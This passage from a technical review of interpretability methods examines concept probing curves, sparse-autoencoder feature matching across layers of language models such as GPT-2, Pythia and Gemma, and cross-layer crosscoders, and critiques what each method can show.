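Henry tested seven concepts, including negation, causation and credibility, in 35 models with 70 million to 14 billion parameters, and found an average of 2.20 regions per concept in each model. This supports Bogdan's finding that one peak is often not enough, but the exact number means little. The regions cover every layer by construction, so even a curve with a single peak has one region that spans the whole network. The count also depends on how far a bump must stand out to qualify as a peak. In GPT-2-XL, the seven concepts had seven regions in total when the threshold was 10% of the curve's maximum, and ten when it was 0.5%.

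For concepts with two peaks, Henry compared the direction that separates A from B at the shallow peak with the one at the deep peak. Their average cosine similarity ranged from 0.12 to 0.41 depending on the concept, compared with about 0.02 for random directions, so the two are related but far from identical. The data don't establish whether the model has two separate representations or one that turns gradually from layer to layer. This matters for refinement chains because gradual turning would leave neighbouring layers similar enough to match even if the two ends of the chain had little in common.

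### Predictions that failed

Henry, an independent researcher, published seven predictions before running the full analysis. The second version of the paper, from August 2026, confirms none of them and retracts several claims the first version made in May.

The prediction with the most practical importance was that removing a concept would work best in the middle of its region, while the model was still assembling it. If d is the direction that separates A from B, scaled to length 1, the intervention removes the state's component along d:

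h′ = h − (h · d) d

Intervening at the best layer should suppress the concept while doing little damage to unrelated text. In older model families such as Pythia and GPT-2, suppression worked about equally well at any layer after the concept had formed. Damage was lowest in late layers, so the best place to intervene was after the region where the concept forms rather than in the middle of it. In Qwen and Gemma, the choice of layer mattered more. In a larger follow-up with 17 concepts, Henry rates the prediction as partly supported, because the region was somewhat useful for choosing a layer but its peak wasn't.

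The suppression results are also partly circular. S measures the distance between two averages, and removing the direction d at a layer reduces that distance to zero there, whatever role d plays in the model. Only the effect that persists to the final layer is informative. Henry's one test that avoids this problem measured the effect on the model's next-token predictions. Removing the direction at the peak had no more effect than removing it at comparable layers elsewhere, and a region's score did not predict how much removal there affected the predictions.

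Another prediction was that concepts would appear in a similar order in different models. The first version reported support from all 26 models it tested. It measured agreement with the average order on a scale from −1 (reversed) through 0 (no relation) to 1 (identical), and the median was 0.47. In the second version, with 29 models, the median is 0.05, which is indistinguishable from zero. It rises to 0.43 if a concept's depth is defined by its tallest peak instead of its highest-scoring region. The follow-up, which used the tallest peak and 17 concepts, found 0.40. There may well be a loose order, but the evidence for it disappears under a reasonable change in the definition of depth.

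Individual peaks have moved just as much. In the first version, credibility in GPT-2-XL peaked at layer 29 of 48. After Henry rebuilt the dataset with 250 pairs of texts, it peaked at layer 45.

The texts are also a concern because one model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, wrote all the pairs for the seven concepts, so the curves reflect how that model portrays each concept. For the follow-up, Henry used texts from 14 models and asked people to check a sample. None of the ten moral valence pairs they rated cleanly contrasted the concept's presence with its absence. Many pairs matched a positive example with a negative one, and both express a moral judgement. A method trained on such pairs finds the direction from bad to good, and the separation curve would not reveal the mistake.

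### Why a rising curve can mislead

Probes can detect some abstract concepts before the model's layers have processed the text. In *What are They Thinking?* (2026), a probe detected the concept of ambition in short texts with 87% accuracy from the average of Llama-3-8B's input embeddings. That average contains no information about word order or context, so the probe can only have relied on which words tend to appear in texts about ambition. In longer texts, this method no longer worked. Such word cues could also explain why probes on Gemma-7B identified hate speech with 74% accuracy at the first layer. The layer at which a concept becomes detectable therefore depends on how strongly the words in the test texts indicate it.

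Researchers can check whether a probe is able to memorise individual words by using control tasks, which *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) describes. They assign random labels to words and train the same kind of probe to predict them. If it does well, success on the real labels is weaker evidence that the probe has found a concept. Testing on words that don't appear in the training texts also helps, though these words can still share a cue with the training words.

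None of these checks shows that the model uses what the probe detects. The same paper describes a more direct test, in which Elazar and colleagues removed the direction that a probe had found and measured how much worse the model performed. A probe can detect information that the model barely uses. In *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026), removing the components behind a probe's score hardly changed the model's output.

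Even when the model does use a concept, the curve doesn't show where it came from. The embeddings of a text determine every later state, so no layer can add information about the text that the embeddings together don't already contain. A rising curve means either that the information has become easier for a linear probe to use, or that attention has moved it to the probed position. Neither has to happen in the layer where accuracy rises most. A concept may have been readable at an earlier word many layers before it was readable at the last one.

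A probe multiplies the state by a direction w, and every earlier layer can contribute to the resulting score through its direct path. Suppose, as an invented example, that each layer ignores the work of the others and uses only the embeddings to estimate whether a text is sarcastic. It adds +1 for yes or −1 for no along w, plus a random error with a standard deviation of 2. If the errors are independent, then after n layers the correct signal has grown to n and the error only to 2√n. The probe is right with probability

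Φ(n / 2√n) = Φ(√n / 2)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Its accuracy is 69% after one layer, 84% after four, 93% after nine and 98% after sixteen. The curve climbs smoothly, as if each layer were refining the previous layer's version of the concept, although no layer has used another's output. A model that did refine the concept step by step could produce exactly the same curve.

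## Matching features between neighbouring layers: refinement chains

Researchers use feature matching to try to connect what they find at one layer with what they find at the next, which a probing curve, with its separate probe at each layer, doesn't do. They pair similar SAE features from neighbouring layers and join the pairs into a refinement chain, which might run from a word stem to a phrase to an idea.

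### Building a chain

The procedure has four steps:

1. Train one SAE on the running state at each layer to get a dictionary of features.
2. For each feature, find the most similar feature in the next layer's dictionary, or in the previous layer's.
3. Keep the pairs whose similarity exceeds a threshold, and join pairs that share a feature.
4. Label each feature. Usually a language model receives the texts on which the feature is most active and writes a short description.

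There are two main ways to measure similarity. Decoder cosine compares the decoder directions of two features, d and d′. If both have length 1, it is simply

cosine = d · d′

Matching features by direction requires only the SAEs' weights. It assumes that a direction means much the same thing in neighbouring layers, which is plausible because all layers add to the same running vector. To measure co-activation instead, researchers run text through the model and correlate the two features' activations across tokens.

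If a layer rotated the whole space, features would keep the same pattern of activity, but the cosine similarity between their decoder vectors in the two layers would fall. Grindrod (2026), in *Sparse Auto-Encoders and Holism about Large Language Models*, describes a way to compare word meanings that rotation also leaves unchanged. On this comparison, two spaces represent a word similarly to the extent that its nearest neighbours are the same in both.

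Researchers must also decide whether several features may share a match. Balagansky, Maksimov and Gavrilov allowed only one-to-one matches in *Mechanistic Permutability*. Their method reorders one layer's features to minimise the total squared difference between paired weights, after adjusting the weights for each feature's activation threshold. One-to-one matching gives every feature a match, even when no good one is left, and it can't represent two features merging into one.

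Under any matching rule, the two ends of a chain can be dissimilar even when every link is close. A cosine of 0.9 corresponds to an angle of about 26 degrees, so if every link rotates the feature's direction the same way, the first and last directions can be at right angles after four links.

### Carried, combined and specialised features in GPT-2

*Evolution of SAE Features Across Layers in LLMs* (Balcells, Lerner and colleagues, 2024) matched features by co-activation in the smallest GPT-2. The team took existing SAEs for the model's 12 layers, each with 24,576 features, ran 10 million tokens through the model and compared about six billion pairs of features. To set a threshold, an experimenter judged whether random pairs had equivalent labels and narrowed the range of correlations until the threshold settled at about 0.95.

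By this standard, more than half of the features appear or disappear at each layer, and about 80% do so in the later layers. The researchers suggest that the model may build up features in early layers, use them later, and then drop them. But the 0.95 threshold is strict, so a feature that becomes slightly more specific would count as one disappearance and one appearance.

Their example of a feature that does pass through concerns panic:

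| Layer | Correlation with the next layer's feature | Automatic label |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.97 | terms related to panic and anxiety |
| 1 | 0.99 | feelings of intense fear or alarm |
| 2 | 0.99 | instances of the word "panic" |
| 3 | 0.99 | feelings of fear or distress |
| 4 | 0.98 | a sense of urgency or crisis |
| 5 | 0.96 | the concept of panic |

The labels change far more than the feature does, so the labels alone could suggest that the model turns a word into a concept. These SAEs take the state entering each layer as input, so at layer 0 the feature can depend only on the current token and its position. It must therefore detect particular tokens, whatever its label. Correlations combine like cosines, so the layer 5 feature must have a correlation of at least 0.64 with this token detector, and the actual value is probably much higher.

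Balcells and colleagues also looked for features that combine earlier ones. For this they treated each feature as on or off, counting it as on when it reached 20% of its maximum activation, and used two one-sided measures:

necessity = how often the earlier feature is on when the later one is on

sufficiency = how often the later feature is on when the earlier one is on

If a later feature has two earlier neighbours that each have a necessity near 1, it behaves somewhat like an AND gate. For example, a layer 2 feature for Estonia was almost never on unless two layer 1 features were both on, one for the Baltic region and one mainly for Estonian place names. Two neighbours that each have a sufficiency near 1 suggest an OR gate. A layer 1 feature for "Life" was on whenever either of two layer 0 features was on. Layer 0 features can depend only on the token, so these two probably respond to different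 tokens that spell the word.

The AND example has a simpler explanation. The later Estonia feature may be a copy of the earlier one, and mentions of Estonia may also activate the Baltic feature. Necessity would then be high for both inputs even if the model had combined nothing. A true AND gate would also have to be on whenever both inputs are on, which necessity doesn't measure.

Other features seem to specialise. One at layer 2 responds to "evidence" in court cases, economics and science, and a related one at layer 4 responds to evidence in court. The paper doesn't report what share of features are combined or specialised, so these examples show that both patterns occur but not how common they are.

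To test whether earlier features affect later ones, the researchers removed earlier features one at a time and measured the change in the later ones. The average effect rose with similarity, but they consider similarity only a weak indicator of the effect. They also tested whether features that seemed to disappear were still in the state but missing from the next SAE's reconstruction, and found no sign of this. The model may still not have erased these features, because the next SAE could represent the same content with two other features. Its reconstruction would then be complete even though the old feature had no match.

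### Flow graphs over attention, MLPs and the running state

Comparing two successive states doesn't show whether attention or the MLP produced a change. In *Analyze Feature Flow to Enhance Interpretation and Steering in Language Models*, Laptev, Balagansky and colleagues (2025) therefore also used SAEs trained on the outputs of those two components. They worked mainly with Gemma 2 2B, a 26-layer model from Google. For each feature in the state after a layer, they looked for the closest decoder direction in the dictionaries for the previous state, the attention output and the MLP output.

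| Best cosine with the previous state | Best cosine with attention or MLP output | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| high | low | the layer carried the feature forward |
| high | high | attention or the MLP processed it |
| low | high | attention or the MLP created it |
| low | low | cosine similarity doesn't explain it |

The researchers matched features backwards one layer at a time, because meanings change too much for direct matching across many layers. They joined the best matches into a *flow graph*, which connects a late feature to its possible earlier versions and to attention and MLP features that may have contributed.

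To test the matches, Laptev and colleagues ran four kinds of text through the model, including short stories and Python code, and recorded which of a feature's three matched predecessors were active when it was. Cosine similarity predicted well whether matched features would be active together. In layers 0 to 5, many features had no active predecessor. Features whose only active predecessor was in the MLP output became more common around layer 18 and then declined, while features carried over from the previous state became more common. The researchers infer that the later layers create fewer new features.

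Feature matching explains least in the early layers, where the evidence for stepwise building is strongest. Patching and decoding indicate that word fragments are mostly joined in these layers.

The researchers then removed predecessors. If a feature has direction v and activation a, they changed the state h to

h + (r − 1) a v

Setting r to 0 removes the feature, and a value above 1 strengthens it. Removing the closest match deactivated the later feature much more often than removing one of the five closest matches at random. When a feature had several active predecessors, removing one usually weakened it less, presumably because the others still contributed.

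Flow graphs also proved useful for steering, which means changing activations to influence what a model writes. To suppress scientific topics, Laptev and colleagues began with ten features, including one for gravity at layer 3 and one for particle physics at layer 24, and used their flow graphs to find related features in other layers. The model then continued a sentence about the biggest problem in theoretical physics. The researchers scored each result as

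(1 − presence of the topic) × coherence

Suppressing the matched features in several layers scored better than suppressing the initial ten, and the result depended less on how strong the intervention was. Strengthening a topic across layers also worked but could make the text less coherent.

This is good evidence that the matched features share a topic and affect the output, but weaker evidence that they are stages of one concept. The baseline intervened on fewer features, and a larger set with the same topic might work as well even if its members weren't linked. The researchers also read the labels and kept only features that stayed on topic, so the result doesn't test chains that an algorithm builds unaided.

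### Similarity that the skip connection provides

A short calculation gives the amount of similarity that the skip connection alone can produce. Suppose that each layer's update is at right angles to everything before it and has 0.2 times the length of the current state. If the state has length L, the next one has length

√(L² + (0.2L)²) = L√1.04 ≈ 1.02L

The update contributes nothing in the direction of the old state, so the dot product of the two states is still L². Their cosine is

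L² / (L · 1.02L) ≈ 0.98

Each further layer multiplies the length by √1.04 again, so the cosine between states n layers apart is

1.04^(−n/2)

The cosine is 0.82 after ten layers and 0.56 after thirty. With larger updates, half as long as the state, it is 0.89 for adjacent layers and 0.33 after ten. Two random directions in GPT-2's 768 dimensions typically have a cosine within a few hundredths of zero. The similarity that copying alone would produce is therefore a suitable baseline for comparing layers, and it is much higher than the similarity of random vectors.

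The same reasoning applies to a single feature. Suppose layer 2 writes 3d into the state, where d is a direction of length 1. 3d stays in the state until a later layer writes −3d. Each SAE in between has to reconstruct a state containing 3d, so training favours an entry close to d in each of them. Matching then finds a long chain of nearly identical features, even though no layer after layer 2 changed this component along the chain.

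*Route Sparse Autoencoder to Interpret Large Language Models* (2025) notes that a set of SAEs trained layer by layer often learns redundant features. Balcells and colleagues likewise describe passed-through features as occupying dictionary entries without adding information. (Other dictionaries, trained on several layers at once, aim to remove this copied content.)

Copying can also explain much of the success of the removal tests. Suppose a feature with direction v has activation 5, and its match in the next layer has direction f, at a cosine of 0.9 to v. Subtracting 5v lowers the next state's component along f by 5 × 0.9 = 4.5 through the skip connection alone. That may well turn the later feature off, even if the layer between them computes nothing relevant. Removing a random choice from the five closest matches should have less effect, because its cosine is lower on average, and this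 is what Laptev and colleagues found.

Removing a match from the MLP output is more informative because it can show which component wrote the feature, but it doesn't show what the MLP used to compute the feature.

A near-perfect match means the layer has barely changed the feature, so refinement would have to appear as a difference between the two features. If a layer responds to a feature with direction d by adding 0.5p, where d and p are unit vectors at right angles, the combined direction has a cosine of 1/√1.25, or about 0.89, with d. The added p could be a refinement, or it could be an unrelated feature that often occurs with d and that the next SAE has merged with it.

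### Steps that cosine matching misses

A layer may also use an existing feature to compute a new one with a different direction. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, features for small size and for antonyms led to a "say large" feature. An MLP could detect the two input features and write "say large" at right angles to both, so its cosine similarity with each would be zero even though they helped cause it. A chain that started from the small-size feature would follow that feature's copy into the next layer and miss the step that produced "say large".

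Droste, Adriano and colleagues (2026), in *Where Decoder Cosine Similarity Fails for SAE Feature Flow Discovery*, measured how often this happens in one layer of Pythia-160M. They looked for triples consisting of a feature s in the state before layer 8, a feature u in that layer's MLP output and a target feature t in the state after it. To find candidates, they compared t's average activation z under different conditions:

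interaction = (z when s and u are active − z when s is active − z when u is active + z overall) / (standard deviation of z)

For example, suppose t has a standard deviation of 1 and averages 0.1 over all tokens, 1 when s is active, 1 when u is active and 6 when both are. The score is 6 − 1 − 1 + 0.1 = 4.1, which suggests that the two features together predict t much better than their separate effects would.

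The researchers then removed u's contribution from the MLP output on tokens where s and u were both active. They counted the effect as strong if t changed by at least two standard deviations. In a smaller run on Gemma-3-4B, they tested only the 30,000 highest-ranked candidates.

| | Pythia-160M, layers 7 to 8 | Gemma-3-4B, layers 21 to 22 |
|---|---|---|
| Triples tested | 262,735 | 30,000 |
| Strong effects | 38,125 | 12,139 |
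| Strong effects with both cosines below 0.7 | 88.0% | 53.6% |
| Strong effects with both cosines below 0.4 | 62.1% | 18.9% |

In Pythia, requiring a cosine of at least 0.7 between t and either s or u when building chains would have missed nearly nine in ten of the strong effects. However, 70.2% of the triples with a cosine of 0.7 or more between u and t had a strong effect. Cosine matching is thus fairly good at identifying features that an MLP writes directly, but a low cosine is poor evidence that two features are unconnected.

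The 88% is a share of triples, not features, and one pair of u and t can appear in many triples with different partners. The threshold may also be lower than it sounds. If a feature has activation 10 on one token in a hundred and zero elsewhere, its standard deviation is about 1, so a change of only a fifth of that activation counts as strong.

The main experiment also removed u, not s, so it doesn't show that s caused the change. In a separate test, Droste and colleagues removed s and measured the effect on u. Of the 4,096 highest-ranked pairs, 91.9% had enough data and showed a strong effect. At least among these pairs, the older feature influences the update that produces the new one, which is the kind of step a refinement chain is meant to capture.

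### Which features persist

Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, compared how well different kinds of features persist from one layer to the next. They separated single-token features, which respond to one word and its variants, from all other features, which they called polysemantic. They compared each GPT-2 feature's similarity across layers 0 and 1 with the similarity of random pairs of vectors. Single-token features scored 10.7 standard deviations above the random average, and polysemantic features scored 4.0.

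Both groups clearly persist more than chance predicts, but the matches aren't necessarily close. At a cosine threshold of 0.3, 86.8% of the layer 0 features had no counterpart at layer 1. Some pairs in deeper layers scored above 50, and since a cosine can't exceed 1, one standard deviation there can be at most about 0.02. If the scale is similar at layer 0, a score of 10.7 corresponds to a cosine only about 0.2 above the random average.

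The sharp change at the start is unsurprising, because the layer 0 SAE in GPT-2 takes the state before any layer has run. From layer 1 to layer 2, only 16% of features lacked a match, and Cho and colleagues put persistence at 60–70% in later steps. Balcells and colleagues used the same family of SAEs and found that only about a fifth of features passed through the later layers, but they required a correlation of 0.95, whereas Cho's group required a cosine similarity of 0.3. The share of features that "persist" is hard to interpret without the measure and threshold, because it depends heavily on both.

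Features that stayed similar also tended to keep their meaning. Cho and colleagues compared the automatic labels of matched features on a scale where 1 means identical. Pairs with match scores above 50 averaged 0.68, and pairs below 5 averaged 0.16. When the researchers inspected the highest-scoring pairs, however, they found mostly single-token features for names such as "Cruz", "Matt" and "Scott". The chains with the strongest matches may therefore be those that carry a word forward with little abstraction.

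### Feature splitting and automatic labels

An SAE can divide the same information into features in several ways, so two dictionaries may differ even when the model's states don't. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) illustrates this with pets. Suppose "pet", "cat" and "dog" are directions of length 1 at right angles to one another. A text about a cat has the state pet + cat, and a text about a dog has the state pet + dog. Dictionaries of three sizes could learn these features:

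| Size | Features |
|---|---|
| 1 | (2 pet + cat + dog)/√6 |
| 2 | (pet + cat)/√2 and (pet + dog)/√2 |
| 3 | pet, cat and dog |

The general feature in the smallest dictionary has a cosine of 0.87 with each of the two features in the next. Each of those two has a cosine of 0.71 with "pet" in the largest. If SAEs at three neighbouring layers learned these dictionaries, a chain could run from pets in general to cats and back to pets, even though the model's states were the same at all three layers.

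Studies usually give all layers dictionaries of equal size, but training can still divide the features differently at each layer. The change from "evidence" in general to evidence in court could be a split of this kind. A useful control would be to train two SAEs on the same layer from different random starting values and match their features. Any features that seemed to appear or disappear would come from differences between the dictionaries, because the layer is the same. Without this baseline, it's hard to know how much of the turnover in GPT-2 comes from the model.

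*Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) matches features across training runs and also checks whether removing either feature in a pair has the same effect on the output. In the image model DINOv2, the share of matched pairs that passed rose between layers 6 and 11. The same check could be applied to SAEs trained on different layers.

Labels can also introduce errors. Balcells and colleagues found a layer 0 feature labelled as being about padding or cushioning that actually responded to the words "pad" and "pads". Another was labelled "a specific geographical location" but responded to the letters "ria". Both had correlations of about 0.99 with features in the next layer that had quite different labels. Matching can therefore expose a bad label, but a chain built on labels alone could make the error look like a change of meaning.

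### Labels and themes at different depths

The idea of refinement is appealing partly because of how feature labels change across layers. Laptev and colleagues describe early features as mostly low-level, such as those for words that start with certain letters, and later features as more abstract. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* gives examples from layer 15 of Llama 3.2 1B, the model's last layer, where one English feature's label includes idioms, filler words and discourse markers, and another's includes numbers, dates and conjunctions. When the researchers multiplied features by the output matrix, those from shallow layers tended to match generic tokens, often in English or a mixture of languages, while those from deeper layers increasingly matched tokens of a particular language.

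These comparisons use different samples of features at each layer and don't follow one concept. Like the neurons from 2022, they can't show that the model builds the later features from the earlier ones. The selection method also favours broad labels. A feature had to be active on more than 10% of tokens and in at least 98% of texts in its language, so a feature for one word or a narrow topic was very unlikely to qualify at any layer.

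One strength of the study is that its SAEs use MLP outputs, which contain what each layer adds and exclude most of what the skip connection carries past it. But the labels are approximate. When a second language model used them to predict where features would be active, it identified 64% of the active examples on average.

In *The Birth of Knowledge*, Sawmya, Adler and Shavit (2025) trained SAEs on selected layers of Pythia-12B, using the state at the last token of about 26,000 exam questions, and applied each SAE to the states of other layers. Features from layers 0 and 2 were highly active at first, became much less active in the middle of the network and partly returned near the output, which doesn't fit a steady progression. Features from layers 10 and 15 were active mainly around their own depth. Sawmya et al. suggest that the network temporarily hides early lexical information and restores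 it for the final prediction.

Matching between neighbouring layers would probably record such a return as one feature disappearing and a new one appearing. But a theme such as physics probably doesn't come back, because early in the network the state at the last token holds little beyond that token and can hardly represent the subject of a question. The first and last layers may instead share directions related to tokens, which would fit the 2022 proposal that late layers turn concepts back into tokens.

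The design adds to the uncertainty. Each SAE had 512 entries and kept only the largest one for each state, so an early direction could remain in the state undetected if another was stronger. The SAE also selected an entry whatever the state contained, so activity at a late layer doesn't guarantee that the entry still has its original meaning. The labels had to pass a test on just ten examples, five that activated the entry and five that didn't.

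### From a chain to a causal claim

The following chain is invented, with most of the intermediate links left out.

| Feature | Layer | Label | Active on | Cosine with A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | the stem "inflat" | "an inflated tyre", "inflation" | 1.0 |
| B | 6 | economic inflation | "the inflation rate" | 0.6 |
| C | 12 | rising prices | "the inflation rate", "everything costs more this year" | 0.3 |

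The model appears to recognise a stem, then a phrase, then an economic concept. This chain can describe at most one of the ways the model computes C, because C is also active on a text without the stem. On texts about the inflation rate, the model might build C from B, directly from A, or from surrounding words such as "prices". C could also be largely a copy of the earlier features, though the low cosine similarity makes that unlikely here.

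Four ablations would distinguish these possibilities. The table gives the expected effect on C in the ideal case.

| Intervention | C is a copy | C is built from B | C is built directly from A | C comes from other words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove A and recompute the later layers | falls | falls | falls | unchanged |
| Remove A but restore B to its original value | unchanged | unchanged | falls | unchanged |
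| Remove B and recompute the later layers | falls | falls | unchanged | unchanged |
| Remove B but keep the later layers' outputs fixed | falls | unchanged | unchanged | unchanged |

The last intervention separates copying from computation, as Csordás and colleagues' test did for whole layers. If the amendment is gradual, C would fall somewhat under this intervention and further when the later layers are recomputed. The difference between the two drops would measure what those layers had added in response to B. Further ablations would have to show that removing C changes the model's answers about prices.

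Each test also needs a control, such as removing an unrelated feature with similar activation. The SAE's reconstruction error should stay in the state, as it did in the experiments by Balcells and colleagues, so that the only change is the missing feature. Because features can compensate for one another, researchers would also have to remove likely substitutes together before they concluded that a link was absent. (Causal tracing applies interventions of this kind to many features at once.)

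The result may still depend on the dictionary. When Cho and colleagues removed single-token features, they checked how far the corresponding token fell in a logit-lens ranking at the same layer. With LlamaScope SAEs, the token stayed within twice its original rank for 96–98% of features. With GemmaScope SAEs on two Gemma 2 models, the figure was 62–71%. These families cover different models, but two sets of SAEs for the same Gemma models also gave different causal effects for the same tokens. A chain would be more convincing if its causal links also appeared with a second, independently trained dictionary.

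## Dictionaries that cover several layers at once

The skip connection carries a feature from one layer to the next, and SAEs trained separately on each layer learn it again each time, so a refinement chain can consist largely of duplicates. To avoid this, researchers have tried training a single dictionary on many layers, so that one entry covers the feature wherever it occurs. They have also tried subtracting whatever an earlier layer already predicts and training each dictionary on the remainder.

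### The crosscoder

Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic took the first approach in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing* (2024). They describe the note as preliminary, comparable to results shown at a lab meeting.

In one of their examples, with layer numbers added here, features 1 and 2 are present from layer 10 onwards, the MLPs in layers 12 and 13 combine them into feature 3, and all three persist to layer 14. Separate SAEs would represent this with 13 features (five copies each of features 1 and 2, and three of feature 3), while an ideal crosscoder, which shares one dictionary across the layers, would need only three.

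A crosscoder gives each feature i a single activation per token, which it computes from the states of all n layers together:

c_i = max(0, e_i(1) · h(1) + e_i(2) · h(2) + … + e_i(n) · h(n) + offset)

Here e_i(l) contains the encoder weights for feature i at layer l. The feature also has a separate decoder direction d_i(l) at each layer, and the reconstruction of layer l is

h(l) ≈ b(l) + c_1 d_1(l) + c_2 d_2(l) + …

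Training minimises the following loss, in which λ sets the balance between accuracy and sparsity:

loss = [sum over layers of |reconstruction error at l|²] + λ [sum over features of c_i (|d_i(1)| + … + |d_i(n)|)]

The length |d_i(l)| is the feature's weight at layer l, and it is near zero where the feature contributes nothing to the reconstruction. The penalty sums these lengths, so a feature with length 1 in each of four layers adds 4 to the penalty, as much as four separate SAE features. If the penalty treated the four directions as one long vector, the feature would add only √(1 + 1 + 1 + 1) = 2, and training would favor spreading features over layers. Although summing the lengths gives no lower penalty for merging duplicates, merging still helps because it frees dictionary entries for other features.

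A crosscoder treats activity in two layers as one feature if the activity occurs on the same texts, even if its direction changes between the layers. Cosine matching, by contrast, pairs features only when their directions are similar.

### Features in an 18-layer model

Lindsey and colleagues trained a crosscoder on all the layers of an 18-layer model and compared it with 18 separate SAEs. For the same total number of features, the crosscoder had a much lower loss. But it needed more computation to reach the same loss, about twice as much at large compute budgets.

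The crosscoder's advantage over the SAEs was greatest in the number of features needed to describe the whole model's activity. Part of this advantage comes from the counting method, because a feature present in all 18 layers counts once for the crosscoder and up to 18 times for the SAEs. The comparison shows that the layers contain a lot of redundant information, which copying through the skip connection would produce anyway.

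In a random sample of 50 features, most had their greatest weight at one layer and less before and after it. The weight sometimes fell off suddenly but often declined gradually, and many features had substantial weight in most or even all layers. The features' directions were much more stable than chance would predict, but they drifted considerably, even across layers where the weight stayed high. One feature persisted through the whole model while its direction changed rapidly.

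Lindsey and colleagues conclude that the skip connection isn't simply relaying these features. That seems right, since a copied component keeps its direction. But as with matched SAE features, some of the drift in direction may come from unrelated components that later layers add on the same texts.

The weights at early layers also need careful interpretation. This crosscoder is *acausal*, meaning that a feature's activation can depend on any layer, including ones later than the layer it helps to reconstruct. Suppose the model first represents economic inflation at layer 12. When the feature for this concept is active, the state at layer 2 usually contains the token "inflation". Unless another feature already accounts for that token, training will give the economic feature some weight at layer 2, pointing in the token's direction. The feature's decoder weights would then extend back to layer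 2, ten layers before the model represents the concept, and its direction would appear to shift gradually from the word to the idea.

Barez and colleagues recommend acausal crosscoders for studying relationships between features after the fact. In a *weakly causal* version, each feature takes its input from one layer and reconstructs that layer and all later ones. A feature must therefore be detectable at its input layer, which rules out the backward extension in the inflation example. With this restriction, the crosscoder needed three to four times as many features to match the acausal version.

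Lindsey and colleagues also tried limiting each feature to a window of neighbouring layers. The loss improved steadily as the window grew from one layer to all of them, without levelling off. If most features had spanned four layers, a window of four should have captured most of the benefit.

### Before and after one MLP

A smaller experiment in the same note bears more directly on how a model builds a concept. Its crosscoder covered only the state before an MLP and the MLP's output. The encoder took only the earlier state as input, while the decoder had to reconstruct both. The features fell into three distinct groups, with their weight mainly before the MLP, mainly in its output, or in both places. The MLP may compute the features in the second group.

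Because the encoder uses only the earlier state, researchers can estimate what a new feature depends on. Earlier feature j contributes to new feature i by

c_j × (d_j · e_i)

where d_j is the earlier feature's decoder direction before the MLP and e_i is the new feature's encoder direction. One new feature responded to words that express uniqueness, such as "special", "particular" and "exceptional". Its strongest inputs each responded to one of these words in particular contexts. Lindsey and colleagues say they often found this pattern, in which specific instances feed a more abstract feature.

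This is what we would expect to see within a single layer if the model builds concepts step by step. But the evidence is anecdotal and comes from the dictionary's weights rather than from removing an input feature in the model.

The features with weight both before the MLP and in its output also help explain the drift, because their directions in the two places were only weakly related on average. The MLP seems to pass on many features in a new direction without changing what they respond to.

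### Which layers a feature depends on

Demou, Koromilas and colleagues (*fmxcoders*, ICML 2026) argue that decoder weights are a misleading guide to how many layers a feature covers. They trained crosscoders on eight middle layers of four models: GPT-2 Small, two Pythia models and Gemma 2 2B. They then calculated two measures of each feature's spread across layers.

*Norm coherence* uses the decoder weights. It is the sum of a feature's weights over the eight layers, divided by the largest of them. *Functional coherence* measures how much the feature's activation depends on each layer's state. To calculate it, the researchers replace the state of layer l with zeros at the crosscoder's input, leave the other seven states unchanged, and record the relative change in the activation:

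S(l) = average of |c − c without layer l| / c

functional coherence = [S(1) + … + S(8)] / [largest S(l)]

A tiny constant added to c avoids division by zero. Both measures run from 1, when everything depends on one layer, to 8, when all layers count equally. For example, if removing the layers one at a time changes a feature's activation by 80%, 40%, 20%, 20% and 0% for the other four, its functional coherence is 1.6/0.8 = 2.

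For standard crosscoders trained on Pythia-410M, norm coherence averaged more than 7 and functional coherence about 2. So a typical feature helps reconstruct nearly all eight layers, but its activation comes from only one or two of them.

Demou and colleagues see this as a failure to learn features that span layers. It may also reflect an arbitrary difference in how the encoder's weights happened to be learned. If the skip connection carries a concept unchanged through all eight layers, the encoder can detect it from one state or take an eighth of the signal from each. The first solution scores 1 and the second scores 8, although the model is the same and the reconstruction could be equally good. Functional coherence therefore describes the dictionary. Measuring it doesn't change anything inside the language model, so it can't show which layers computed the concept.

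Decoder weights can also mislead in the opposite way, by making a shared feature look specific to one condition. *ChronoLens* (2026), which uses crosscoders to compare languages and historical periods instead of layers, warns that this happens when training suppresses the shared direction in one condition or divides one mechanism among several features. As a control, the study trains a "null" crosscoder with the same settings and requires the real one to find at least twice as many condition-specific features. A comparable control for layers would be a crosscoder trained on artificial states in which copying is the only change.

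### Factorised and masked crosscoders

Demou and colleagues changed the crosscoder in two ways to make features depend on more layers. The first is *factorisation*. A standard crosscoder has independent weights for every combination of state dimension j, feature i and layer l. In the simpler of their two designs, the encoder weights instead come from a limited number R of shared patterns:

E(j, i, l) = sum over r from 1 to R of W(j, r) U(i, r) V(l, r)

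W describes directions in the state, V describes patterns across layers, and U specifies how much each feature uses each combination of direction and pattern. Changing one shared pattern affects many features and layers together. The main results come from a more flexible version, in which the same layer pattern can act differently for different features.

The second change is *masking*, which replaces each layer's state with zeros with 5% probability during training, independently for every token. The crosscoder still has to reconstruct all eight original states. About 34% of tokens (1 − 0.95⁸) are missing at least one layer. A feature that depends on a single layer fails whenever that layer is missing, so training favours features that can draw on several.

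Together, the two changes roughly doubled average functional coherence, to about 4, but neither did so alone. They also reduced reconstruction error by 25–50% compared with standard crosscoders. To test how well single features capture known concepts, the researchers chose the feature that best identified a class in each of six classification tasks, such as sorting news stories by topic. The table shows average F1 scores, in per cent.

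| Model | Separate SAEs | Standard crosscoder | Factorised | Factorised and masked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 65.7 | 67.6 | 78.3 | 73.5 |
| Pythia-410M | 65.0 | 47.4 | 74.3 | 68.1 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 64.6 | 47.0 | 78.4 | 71.2 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 64.8 | 51.2 | 81.9 | 73.0 |

The factorised version without masking produced the best features for every model, though their functional coherence was still only about 2 on Pythia-410M. Adding masking made features depend on more layers and lowered their scores, so wider dependence on layers can't explain the improvement in classification.

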